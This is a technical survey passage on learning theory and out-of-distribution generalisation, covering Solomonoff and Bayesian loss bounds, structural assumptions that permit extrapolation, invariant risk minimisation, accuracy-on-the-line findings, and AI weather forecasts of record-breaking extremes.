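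In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner that considers every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. It gives more weight to shorter programs and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Suppose a C-bit program μ generates the labels, possibly at random, and the learner gives μ a prior weight of at least 2^(−C). The loss on each label is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the learner gave that label.

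The learner's probability for a whole sequence of labels is the weighted average of the probabilities that all the programs give it. This average is at least the contribution of μ alone:

learner's probability of the labels ≥ 2^(−C) × μ's probability of the labels

By the rules of probability, the left-hand side is also the product of the learner's successive predictions. Taking logarithms gives

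learner's total loss ≤ μ's total loss + C

The total excess loss is at most C bits, however long the sequence. If the labels are not random, μ's loss is zero. When the learner makes a mistake, it has given the correct label a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit to its loss. It therefore makes at most C mistakes. The halving bound has the same form, with N equally weighted functions and C = log₂ N.

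Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, describes a version of Solomonoff's learner that predicts labels from inputs, which can come from anywhere. No computer can run Solomonoff's learner, so Bushnaq also considers one restricted to programs within a fixed length, running time and memory. Its total loss is at most that of any program within those limits plus that program's length in bits, so it predicts well if some short program within the limits does.

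### From programs to neural networks

Bushnaq then replaces programs with the weights of a neural network. The learner starts with a uniform prior over a bounded region of weight space, updates it by Bayes' rule after every label, and predicts with the average over the posterior. Choose any setting of the weights w\* and any tolerance ε. Let C(w\*, ε) be minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of the prior taken up by weights whose log-probabilities, also in base 2, are within ε of those of w\* for every label on every possible input. Over N labels,

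learner's expected total loss ≤ expected total loss of w\* + C(w\*, ε) + Nε

The proof has the same structure as Solomonoff's:

1. The learner's probability for all the labels is an average over the whole prior.
2. Discarding all weights except those close to w\* can only reduce this average.
3. Each of the remaining settings gives the N labels at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w\* gives them.
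4. Taking logarithms turns the share of the prior into C(w\*, ε) and the factor 2^(−Nε) into Nε.

Step 3 holds for any sequence of inputs because the weights are close to w\* on every input. The learning coefficient in singular learning theory also measures a volume of good weights, but there weights count as good if they are close to the truth on average under P. Such weights can be far off on inputs that are rare or absent under P. Bushnaq says the stricter requirement, closeness on every input, is needed for a bound that does not assume i.i.d. data.

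For example, suppose a classifier with two weights gives label 1 log-odds of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the prior for each weight is uniform between −5 and 5, and each input lies between −1 and 1. Its loss on each prediction is within ε = 0.01 bits of the loss of w\* if the distances of the two weights from their values in w\* add up to at most 0.0069. If w\* is not at the edge of the prior, about a millionth of the prior satisfies this, so C is at most about 20 bits. Over 1,000 predictions, the learner's expected loss then exceeds that of w\* by at most 20 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 30 bits.

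If x₂ were zero for every possible input, only w₁ would matter and C would be at most about 9.5 bits. A weight that has no effect on the training predictions adds nothing to a PAC-Bayes bound, but it adds about 10 bits to this one. If x₂ is zero throughout training and then begins to vary, the learner has to learn w₂ after the shift, and the extra bits allow for its loss while it learns.

The result also depends on which inputs count as possible. If x₁ and x₂ could be arbitrarily large, even a tiny difference in the weights would produce a large difference in some prediction, so C would be infinite and the bound vacuous. Bushnaq points out that excluding inputs the network will never receive, such as images above a certain brightness, can tighten the bound, but this requires an assumption about Q.

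Nobody yet knows how large C is for practical networks. Bushnaq asks whether the sampling methods for estimating the learning coefficient could also estimate C, and whether a uniform prior over weights favours the same functions as a prior over programs. Bushnaq suspects that it doesn't for some architectures, since a family of polynomials also meets the proof's definition of a network. The theorem covers only exact Bayesian learning, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent.

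### When the mistakes happen

All these online bounds limit a total, so they allow every mistake to come after the shift. Suppose that all the functions in a class agree on outdoor photographs but label 1,000 particular indoor photographs in every possible way. The class has 2^1000 functions, so the halving algorithm makes at most 1,000 mistakes. Outdoor photographs don't rule out any of these functions, so the algorithm can label a million of them correctly and then get all 1,000 indoor ones wrong. Its error rate is then 100% on the indoor photographs but below 0.1% overall.

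At that point the learner has made all the mistakes the bound allows and will label the same photographs correctly from then on. A model that stopped updating when training ended would repeat its mistakes every time those photographs came up. The bounds do not cover such a model. Most deployed classifiers are of this kind, because their weights are fixed and they do not receive the correct label after each prediction.

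We can apply the bounds after training by restarting the count of mistakes at the shift and using the posterior as the new prior. Suppose the true rule then holds a share p of the total weight, and the learner predicts the label with the most weight behind it. By the halving argument, it makes at most log₂(1/p) further mistakes, which is three if p is 1/8. If p is more than one half, the weighted vote is right on every input, even if the learner never updates again.

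Training on P does not change the odds between functions that agree on the support of P. So p can exceed one half only if the prior gives the true rule more weight than all the other functions that agree with it on that support combined.

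## Guarantees from assumptions about what stays the same

A learner that must label every input can still have a guarantee outside the support of P if it knows enough about the form of the true function. Suppose each input has two parts, a and b, which can each be 0 or 1, and the true function is additive, f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b). The training data contain three of the four combinations:

| | b = 0 | b = 1 |
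|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 2 | 5 |
| a = 1 | 4 | ? |

When a is 0, changing b from 0 to 1 adds 3. In an additive function, the same change must also add 3 when a is 1, so f(1, 1) = 4 + 3 = 7. This value is exact even though (1, 1) has probability zero under P.

If the true function also has an interaction term, c × a × b, then f(1, 1) is 7 + c. This term is zero for all three training combinations, so the training data are the same for every c, and we cannot use them to check whether c is zero. If we instead assume that f is a product, g(a) × h(b), the same data imply that changing b multiplies the value by 2.5, so f(1, 1) is 10.

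Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, measure how much such an assumption helps. For a class of functions, let

τ = max over f and f′ in the class of E_Q[(f − f′)²] / E_P[(f − f′)²]

If the class contains the true function, then under the squared loss any model h in the class has R_Q(h) ≤ τ × R_P(h). For the class of all bounded functions, τ is the largest density ratio, which is infinite if Q puts probability outside the support of P. A smaller class can have a finite τ even then. In the example, an additive model's error at (1, 1) equals its error at (0, 1) plus its error at (1, 0) minus its error at (0, 0). If P gives the three training combinations equal probability and Q contains only (1, 1), then τ = 9. A mean squared error of 0.01 in training therefore guarantees a mean squared error of at most 0.09 on the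 new combination.

### Additive functions

In a larger table, an additive function can fill in most of the entries from a few. Suppose a and b have 100 possible values each, and each value is drawn as a dot, with a line between two dots whenever P contains that combination. Dong and Ma prove that τ is finite if each individual value of a or b that occurs under Q also occurs under P, and a path of lines joins any two dots. Alternately adding and subtracting the known entries along the path between two dots gives their missing entry, as in 5 − 2 + 4 = 7. Since 199 lines can connect 200 dots, 199 well-chosen combinations determine all 10,000 entries.

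Training data can include every value of each input and still not determine the unknown entries. If the data contain only f(0, 0) = 2 and f(1, 1) = 7, the lines form two separate pieces. We can then add any amount to g(1) and subtract it from h(1) without changing either known entry, but f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) change.

Dong and Ma's bound on τ is 2/λ₂ times the largest density ratio for any single value of a or b. λ₂ is an eigenvalue that measures how well connected the dots are, and it is zero when the dots form disconnected groups. In the three-entry example, λ₂ is 1/2 and the largest ratio is 3, so the bound is 12, while τ is actually 9.

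They prove a similar result for real-valued features. If each feature has the same distribution under P and Q, and each pair of features is jointly Gaussian under P, then τ is at most the number of features divided by the smallest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix under P. For two features with a correlation of 0.9 under P, that eigenvalue is 0.1 and τ is at most 20, even if the correlation under Q is completely different. Their example is predicting lightning from rainfall and temperature. Cold and rain are more strongly correlated on the west coast of the United States than on the east coast, although the two coasts have similar ranges of temperatures.

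Ordinary neural networks have no such guarantee, because they can represent interactions. Dong and Ma show that once Q reaches outside the support of P, and under a mild further condition, there are two-layer networks that agree perfectly on P and behave very differently on Q. Their bound does allow for a true function that is only approximately additive. If the best additive function has a squared error of ε, averaged over P and Q together, then

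R_Q(h) ≤ 4τ × R_P(h) + (8τ + 4) × ε

Like the joint error λ, ε includes errors under Q, so labels from P cannot determine it.

*Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) describes exactly which new combinations the training data determine when the function is additive and the input has any number of parts. It writes each combination as a list of zeros and ones that marks the value of every part. The training data determine a new combination if its list is a weighted sum of the training lists, with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative. For (1, 1) in the example, the weights are 1, 1 and −1.

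A developer can test additivity when P contains more combinations than necessary. Under additivity, the two diagonals of any rectangle in the table have equal sums, which can be checked wherever all four corners are known. A clear difference refutes the assumption, but equality in the known rectangles does not establish it for the unknown ones. With only 199 connecting entries, there are no complete rectangles, and an additive function can fit any values.

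### Interactions without combined data

Sometimes the interaction is exactly what a researcher wants to predict, for example when estimating the effect of two drugs together from trials of each drug alone. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, do this by making an assumption about random variation. A simple case of their model is

Y = g(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε)

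where x₁ and x₂ are the doses, ε is standard normal noise and g is an unknown increasing function. Because the noise enters before g is applied, it shows how g behaves even when both doses are zero. The median response of untreated patients is g(0), their 84th percentile is g(1) and their 97.7th percentile is g(2).

Suppose g is the exponential function, so these three values are 1, 2.7 and 7.4. If one unit of either drug alone raises the median to 2.7, then β₁ and β₂ are both 1. The median with both drugs is g(2), or 7.4, whereas adding their separate effects would give 1 + 1.7 + 1.7 = 4.4. The full model also has additive terms and can have several interaction terms, as long as their sum always rises, or always falls, with ε.

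If the variation is measurement error added after g, the spread among untreated patients contains no information about g, so the method has no basis. *Engression* (2023) had already used this distinction for extrapolation in general, and found that larger noise helps when it is added before the nonlinear function. Data on single drugs can test whether the same g fits the distribution of responses at every dose, but not whether the two drugs combine inside g as assumed. The guarantee also applies only to models that meet the theorem's conditions, and Šola and colleagues note that their neural networks do not enforce all of them.

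### Extrapolation as matrix completion

Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, turn extrapolation along a single range into the problem of filling in a table. They write an input x as x′ + Δ, where x′ is a training input, called the anchor, and Δ is the difference from it. If the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, a test input of 1.5 can be written as 0.8 + 0.7. The anchor 0.8 and the difference 0.7 (for example, between 0.1 and 0.8) both occur in training, but not in combination.

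The table has a row for each difference and a column for each anchor. Netanyahu and colleagues assume that each entry is the inner product of p numbers that depend on the difference and p numbers that depend on the anchor, so that the table has rank at most p. For the square function, p is 3:

(x′ + Δ)² = 1 × x′² + 2Δ × x′ + Δ² × 1

The rank p is 2 for the sine and 10 for its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial, so assuming a rank of 2 would rule out the polynomial.

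When p is 1, every entry is a product, and three corners of a rectangle determine the fourth, as in 5 × 4 / 2 = 10. For larger p, three blocks of the table determine a fourth block in a similar way. The theorem has three conditions:

- The training pairs cover three of the four blocks, and the density ratios involved are at most κ.
- The true table has rank at most p, and its entries are at most M in size.
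- Within the first block, the numbers for the differences and for the anchors vary in all p directions, by at least an amount σ².

If the training risk is at most σ²/(4κ), then under the squared loss

test risk ≤ training risk × κ² × (1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴)

With κ = 2, M = 1 and σ² = 1/2, the factor is 1,028, so guaranteeing a test risk of 0.01 requires a training risk of about 0.00001.

The conditions also limit how far the guarantee extends. Training inputs between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so an anchor plus a familiar difference is at most 2. As the test input approaches 2, the blocks the theorem needs become narrower, which raises κ and lowers σ², so the bound becomes vacuous before the input reaches 2. Filling in a whole missing block is also harder than filling in entries missing at random. *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (2023) notes that when entries are missing at random, the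 table's singular values only need to have a finite sum. When entries are missing systematically, results usually assume an exactly low rank or a sharp drop between neighbouring singular values.

A developer can check whether a low rank fits the pairs in training, but not whether it holds for the missing block. For example, a function that is zero up to 1 and then rises has only zeros in its training table, which a model of any rank can fit.

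*Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to whole tasks. The anchor is a familiar task, and a learned transformation turns it into the new one. In the paper's example, a cannon has fired test shots at speeds from 30 to 60, and hitting the target requires a speed of 65. The model starts from the trajectory at 60 and applies the change it has learned for an increase of 5. At test time, the model is given a few examples of the new task and uses them to choose an anchor and a transformation.

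They tested language models on two-step text transformations whose steps had not appeared together in training. Their method gave the right output for 45.3% of 200 new combinations, compared with 19.8% for a model prompted with examples and 30.2% for one that reasoned step by step and took a majority vote over 16 attempts. A version given the correct two steps reached 76.0%. The method normally requires information during training about which tasks are related and how. When a model trained on the single steps had to infer these relations itself, accuracy fell to 40.6%.

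Ousherovitch and Wang also state an error bound, adapted from the one for matrix completion. Its coverage condition is too weak because it requires only that each anchor and each transformation occur somewhere in training. If a table has rank 1 and we know only f(0, 0) = 2 and f(1, 1) = 10, the other two entries must multiply to 20, but they could be 4 and 5 or 2 and 10. The guarantee needs the three blocks that Netanyahu and colleagues require.

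### Smooth functions

A holomorphic function equals a convergent power series around every point of some region of the complex plane. If that region is connected, then by the identity theorem the function's values on any interval in it, however short, determine the function throughout the region. This rules out a function that is zero on the training interval and rises outside it. But the theorem requires exact values at infinitely many points. Two holomorphic functions can be almost equal on an interval and far apart outside it, as sine and its Taylor polynomials are.

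Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, work out how far one can extrapolate from a finite, noisy sample. They first review the case of a single input that lies between −1 and 1 in training and between −ω and ω in testing. Let ζ(ω) = ω + √(ω² − 1), and let ρ measure the size of the ellipse in the complex plane on which the function is holomorphic. Polynomials fitted to exact data converge to the true function if ζ(ω) is less than ρ. For example, 1/(1 + x²) is smooth for every real x but infinite at the imaginary number i, so ρ is about 2.41 and ω must be less than about 1.41.

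Noise is a more serious obstacle, because a polynomial of degree n can magnify errors in the fit by a factor of up to about n × ζ(ω)ⁿ. For example, if ω = 1.25 and n = 20, ζ(ω) is 2 and the factor is about 21 million. A lower degree keeps the factor small but makes the approximation improve much more slowly.

For functions of many inputs, Adcock and colleagues prove that the error can fall at a useful rate without this instability. They describe the function by numbers b₁, b₂ and so on, which are small for inputs on which it depends very smoothly, and by a budget ε for how far it extends into the complex plane. If the numbers b decrease fast enough, the error from m noiseless examples falls roughly as m^(1 − 1/p), ignoring logarithms, where p lies between 0 and 1. When every input has the same test range, the guarantee covers

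ω < ½ (r + 1/r), where r = (1 + ε/(b₁ + b₂ + …))^(p/(2 − p))

Suppose ε equals the sum of the b's. For p = 1/2 the error falls as 1/m, but ω must be less than 1.027. For p = 2/3 it falls only as 1/√m, and ω can be up to 1.061. In 100 dimensions, even the box with ω = 1.027 has about 93% of its volume outside the training box. The test range can also grow without limit for later inputs if their b's shrink quickly enough.

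The bound holds for any Q within the test box, even one wholly outside the support of P. The developer must know the box in advance because the set of candidate models depends on ω. Training does not require the b's or ε, but whether the function can be extrapolated as far as the test box depends on them. Adcock and colleagues say they are usually unknown in practice. Mathematical analysis of the underlying equations sometimes supplies them, but a finite sample cannot, because some function that is not holomorphic fits it equally well.

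They also describe their polynomial method as generally impractical to compute. The version for neural networks uses specially constructed networks whose hidden weights can take only certain values. In experiments with ordinary networks, the error on shifted test data fell as the training set grew, though more slowly than the error in distribution. The tasks included predicting the weight of an aircraft wing and learning an operator, which turns one function into another, for the equations of fluid flow. The theory also covers operators, and allows test functions that are rougher than those in training.

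### Dynamical systems

Many physical systems change behaviour abruptly when a control parameter, such as temperature or infection rate, passes a threshold. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) try to predict behaviour beyond such a threshold from data on one side of it. They assume that the parameter q enters the equations linearly, dx/dt = f₀(x) + q × f₁(x), as it does in many standard models of epidemics, chemical reactions and the weather.

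A flexible model can still fail, for a reason similar to the one in the earlier example of the unused weight. Only a few interactions really change with q, and training determines how q affects those, but it may leave spurious effects on all the others. These spurious effects are harmless within the training range but grow in proportion to q outside it. Trede and colleagues penalise them, which amounts to assuming that q acts on only a few parts of the system. They also let q affect the position of an equilibrium and the dynamics around it separately.

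One test used models trained on the Lorenz equations, a simplified description of atmospheric convection, with only parameter values for which the system settles down. The penalised model reproduced the chaotic behaviour that begins at a value of about 24.74, while the model without the penalty did not. Predictions for new values came from fitting a formula to the relation between q and the model's internal features and extending it, which requires a further assumption about the form of that relation.

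For models that advance in fixed time steps, Trede and colleagues also calculate a limit on the range of reliable extrapolation. The simplest case is dx/dt = q × x. Over a step of length s, the true system multiplies x by

e^(qs) = 1 + qs + (qs)²/2 + …

A model whose coefficients are linear in q can match 1 + qs but not the next term. If the step is 0.1 and the developer tolerates an error of 0.02 in the multiplier, the error reaches that limit at q = 2. For larger systems, the same calculation uses the trained model's matrices and needs no data from the new range.

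The result is only an upper limit on the range. Beyond it, the leading error exceeds the tolerance even if the model has learned everything else correctly. The model may still be wrong within the limit if q acts on more parts of the system than assumed or enters the equations in a different way. A poor fit inside the training range can reveal such problems, but a good fit does not rule them out.

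*Extrapolating learned dynamics across bifurcations based on generalized synchronization* (2026) also recovers behaviour beyond the training range, using a different type of model. It suggests that the identity theorem may help explain this, but calls the connection to finite training data conjectural.

### Why ReLU networks become linear

A network's architecture determines how it behaves far from its training data. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU outputs max(0, w·x + b). As x moves along a straight line, the ReLU switches between zero and a linear function at most once. A network with N hidden units therefore has at most N switches along the line, and its output is exactly linear beyond the last one. Deeper ReLU networks can have many more switches, but the number is still finite, so they also eventually become linear in every direction.

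Such a network cannot follow a curve indefinitely. If it fits x² between −1 and 1 and continues with the slope it has at the edge, it predicts 1 + 2 × 9 = 19 at x = 10, where the correct value is 100. A linear true function is easier to extrapolate, but the network can still get it wrong if its slope changes just outside the training range.

A network's predictions outside the training range depend on its activation function. *Improving predictions by nonlinear regression models from outlying input data* (2020) compares networks with three activation functions, fitted to 100 noisy values of x + 0.2x². Their predictions were very similar within the training range but quite different outside it. In all three cases, extending the fitted curve as a straight line from the edge of the data came closer to the true function than the network did.

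A designer can use this knowledge by building the nonlinear steps of a problem into the network, so that it has to learn only a linear one. To find shortest routes on a map, a standard algorithm repeatedly sets

distance to u = smallest value of (distance to v + length of road from v to u), over all neighbours v

A graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring points, can include the minimum as a fixed operation, so it needs to learn only the sum inside the brackets. Networks built this way have found shortest routes on graphs larger than those in training. A network that instead adds up the information from neighbouring points has to learn the minimum, which is not linear. In either case, training data cannot confirm that the step apart from the minimum stays linear for distances longer than any in the data.

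### Longer inputs

A language model may meet inputs longer than any it saw in training. Short inputs can determine the correct answers on long ones if the rule is simple enough. Suppose the labels come from a finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states and accepts or rejects the string according to its final state. Chen, Ma and Li (2025) show in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* that if the true automaton has n states, a learner can identify the rule from the correct labels for all strings of length up to 2n − 2 by picking the smallest automaton that fits them.

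The reason is a classical argument about two automata with at most n states each:

1. Put all their states, at most 2n, into two groups, accepting and rejecting.
2. Split a group whenever reading one more symbol takes two of its members into different groups.
3. Repeat until a round produces no new split. After that, no longer string can separate the states that remain together.

The number of groups starts at two and never exceeds 2n, so at most 2n − 2 rounds can split a group. So if the two automata disagree on any string, they disagree on one of length 2n − 2 or less. For ten states and two symbols, the learner needs the labels of all 524,287 strings of up to 18 symbols, and is then right on strings of every length. But the learner can't confirm from short strings alone that ten states are enough. An automaton with about 10,000 states could follow the same rule for 1,000 symbols and then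 reverse every answer.

For richer classes there may be no such formula. Chen, Ma and Li prove that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length for context-free grammars, which can describe nested brackets. But they give a bound for a class of simple counting programs that one-layer transformers can run. The required training length grows at most as the square of the precision of the numbers in the program.

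Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove a more general result that doesn't specify a length. They consider a learner that chooses, from the transformers that fit all inputs up to half the maximum length, one with nearly the smallest complexity penalty. If a single idealised transformer can perform the task at every length, using positions only in local or periodic ways, the learner's choice is correct up to the full length once the maximum length is large enough. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, estimate how long the training inputs must be for some one-layer and two-layer transformers. Their result requires that what happens inside the transformer on longer inputs can be reproduced on shorter ones.

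These theorems concern idealised learners, not gradient descent, and the developer must assume that the task belongs to the right class. Ousherovitch and Wang tested a related kind of extrapolation, to longer rules. They fine-tuned language models to tell whether a hidden set of two to five bits contained an odd number of ones, then tested them on sets of six. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 52.9% accuracy, close to chance. Their method, which extends a solved task by one bit, reached 66.1%, and 100% when they specified which solved task to extend.

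### Invariance across training environments

Data from several environments, such as different hospitals, can show which relations change and which do not. Suppose that hospitals want to predict the severity of an illness, Y, from a patient's exposure to its cause, X₁, and a laboratory reading, X₂:

Y = X₁ + N

X₂ = Y + E

All the variables have mean zero, and the noise N has variance 1 everywhere. At the first hospital, X₁ and the reading's error E both have variance 1. At the second, X₁ has variance 4 and E has variance 2.

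At the first hospital, the best prediction is ½X₁ + ½X₂, with a mean squared error of 0.5. At the second, it is ⅔X₁ + ⅓X₂. Predicting from X₁ alone gives a larger error, 1, at both hospitals, but the relation between X₁ and Y is the same at both. Suppose a third hospital resembles the first but records the reading with the opposite sign, so that X₂ = −Y + E. The first hospital's formula has an error of 3.5 there, while predicting from X₁ alone still gives an error of 1.

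Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (2016), looks for such relations by testing whether each subset of the inputs has the same relation to Y in all training environments. It then keeps only the inputs that belong to every subset that passes. In the example, with enough data, only the subset {X₁} passes.

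The guarantee rests on the assumption that Y depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment. If each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant subset at most 5% of the time, the set of direct causes passes with probability at least 95%. When it does, every input the method keeps is a direct cause. If the environments are too similar, many subsets pass and the method may keep nothing. If no subset passes, the data contradict the assumption. But passing the test at two hospitals does not show that the relation will hold at a third, which might have a treatment that changes how exposure affects severity.

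Invariant causal prediction needs inputs that are already meaningful variables, which pixels are not. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed learning a representation of the input for which the same final classifier is best in every training environment. They tested the method on coloured images of handwritten digits in two classes, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. The colour agreed with the label for 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 17% accuracy on the test images, and invariant risk minimisation reached 67%. A classifier that recognised the digit perfectly and ignored the colour would have reached 75%.

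Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked how many environments such a method needs. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, and k spurious features have a relation that varies. In environment e, the spurious features have mean μ_e for one class and −μ_e for the other. A combination of them with weights v appears invariant if its mean is the same in every training environment and its variance does not change:

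v·μ₁ = v·μ₂ = … = 1

With equal variances, this gives one equation per environment and k unknown weights. The equations have a solution if there are at most k environments and their means are linearly independent. The spurious combination then appears invariant, and using it lowers the training error. With more than k environments there is generally no solution, and Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski prove that for linear representations the method then uses only the truly invariant features. With 1,000 spurious features, five hospitals are far too few environments. For nonlinear representations, they construct a predictor that almost satisfies the method's criterion in training but fails on test distributions that differ enough from the training ones.

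*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared invariant risk minimisation and other methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets, using the same network and the same tuning effort for every method. No method beat ordinary training on the pooled data by more than one percentage point on average. Each dataset contained only three to six domains, so the result does not contradict the theorem about large numbers of environments, but it suggests that earlier reports of larger gains owed much to weaker baselines. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also stress that a method is incomplete without a way to choose its settings, because the developer has no labels from the test domain to guide the choice.

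Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) found similar results on *WILDS*, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice. They tested invariant risk minimisation, group DRO and a method that matches features across domains, and none consistently improved on ordinary training. In *SWAD*, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) did report a clear gain, averaging about three points across five of the datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used. Their method does not look for invariant features, but averages a network's weights over many training steps to reach a flatter minimum.

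## How accurate models are under distribution shift

A model with no guarantee under Q may still be accurate there. Across the many kinds of shift that researchers have measured, accuracy under Q usually rises and falls with accuracy under P. Some shifts are exceptions, and labelled data from P do not show in advance which ones.

### Accuracy on the line

In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 3 to 15 percentage points, similar to the drops on ImageNet described earlier. But models that were more accurate on the old test sets were also more accurate on the new ones, where the differences between models were larger. If the drops had come from years of tuning models to the old test images, later models should have improved less on the new images than on the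 old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the models could not generalise to slightly harder images.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a similar pattern for many other shifts. When they plotted each model's accuracy under Q against its accuracy under P, the points lay close to a line. This held for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose. It also held across network designs, training settings, training times and amounts of data.

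The relation is tighter than domain adaptation theory would suggest. If λ plus half the HΔH-divergence is 0.2, a model with 5% error under P has at most 25% error under Q, and a model with 6% error under P has at most 26%. The bound allows the first model to be much worse than the second under Q, but in these experiments the better model under P was usually better under Q too.

The shift gap can be large even when models fall on the line, and locating the line requires labelled examples from Q. The line also helps little in choosing between models that are almost equally accurate under P, such as the 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for a dataset of tissue images.

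### When better models do worse

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) showed that higher accuracy in distribution can also go with lower accuracy out of distribution. On several real datasets, the models that did best out of distribution were less accurate in distribution than some other models.

The earlier hospital example shows how this can happen. The prediction is (1 − w)X₁ + wX₂, where X₁ is a patient's exposure to the cause of the illness, X₂ is a laboratory reading, and w is the weight on the reading. The third hospital records the reading with the opposite sign.

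| Weight on the reading, w | Mean squared error at the first hospital | Mean squared error at the third hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 1.875 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Every improvement at the first hospital makes the model worse at the third. A researcher who only compared models trained to do well at the first hospital might never see this, because those models would all have a weight near 0.5. Any remaining differences between them might come from how much data each had, which would affect error at both hospitals in the same direction. Teney and colleagues similarly criticise studies that select models by their accuracy in distribution, because such studies necessarily miss the models that do best under shift whenever the two accuracies are inversely related.

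The positive relation also reversed for the Bayesian averaging that Izmailov and colleagues tested and the wrong-frequency features that Aguilar and colleagues tried, both of which helped under P and hurt under Q. The relation is therefore common but not guaranteed. It should hold when the features that improve predictions under P also improve them under Q, but we cannot establish this from data from P. Sharpness is similarly unreliable as a predictor, since its correlation with the gap changes sign between datasets.

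### Predicting accuracy from agreement

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate accuracy under Q without any labels from Q:

1. Train several networks and measure how often each pair gives the same label, first on inputs from P and then on inputs from Q.
2. Fit a line that relates the pairs' agreement under Q to their agreement under P.
3. Use the same line to convert each network's accuracy under P into an estimate of its accuracy under Q.

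The last step works because, for neural networks, the line for agreement has turned out to have nearly the same slope and intercept as the line for accuracy. For example, suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of inputs from P and 78% of inputs from Q, and another pair agrees on 95% and 84%. On the line through these two points, agreement under Q is 1.2 times agreement under P, minus 30 percentage points. For a network with 92% accuracy under P, the estimated accuracy under Q is 1.2 × 92 − 30 = 80.4%.

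The method outperformed earlier ones on a wide range of networks and shifts, but the paper does not claim that the pattern always holds. The developer can check part of the pattern by testing whether agreement follows a line. If it does not, that is a warning not to use the estimate. This check would not reveal mistakes that all the networks share. If every network relies on grass to recognise cows, they may all give the same wrong answer for a cow on a beach.

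Like any method that uses only unlabelled inputs from Q, this one also cannot detect a change in the labelling rule.

### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting is a useful test case because AI models can be compared with physics-based models, which calculate future weather from equations of atmospheric motion rather than learning from examples. AI models learn from several decades of past weather, so one might expect them to be less accurate on weather more extreme than any in those decades.

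Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this by comparing three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that also supplied the AI models' training data. For each calendar month and each cell in a grid covering all land except Antarctica, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can set records in many neighbouring cells.

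Over the whole year, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts), and all three AI models predicted wind more accurately than HRES at nearly all lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were generally too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a soft cap near the most extreme training values and conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

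*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a perfect forecast of the average would show part of this pattern. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES computes one possible outcome. Suppose the temperature on many similar days follows a normal distribution with a mean of 39 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the old record is 40 °C. The best forecast by squared error is then 39 °C on all of these days. The table shows the result of scoring this forecast only on the hottest of them.

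| Days included | Average temperature | Average error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Above 40 °C | 40.5 °C | 1.5 °C too low |
| Above 41 °C | 41.4 °C | 2.4 °C too low |
| Above 42 °C | 42.3 °C | 3.3 °C too low |

The error grows almost linearly with the margin, even though the forecast is ideal and does not depend on the old record. Scoring a model only on observed extremes also favours models that predict extremes too often, because false alarms don't lower the score.

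Because of this problem, Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had predicted a record, and HRES still had smaller errors. They scored most of the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own estimate of current conditions, which is standard practice. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, scoring all the models against the same reference each time. For temperature records two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors against its own estimate. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors against either reference.

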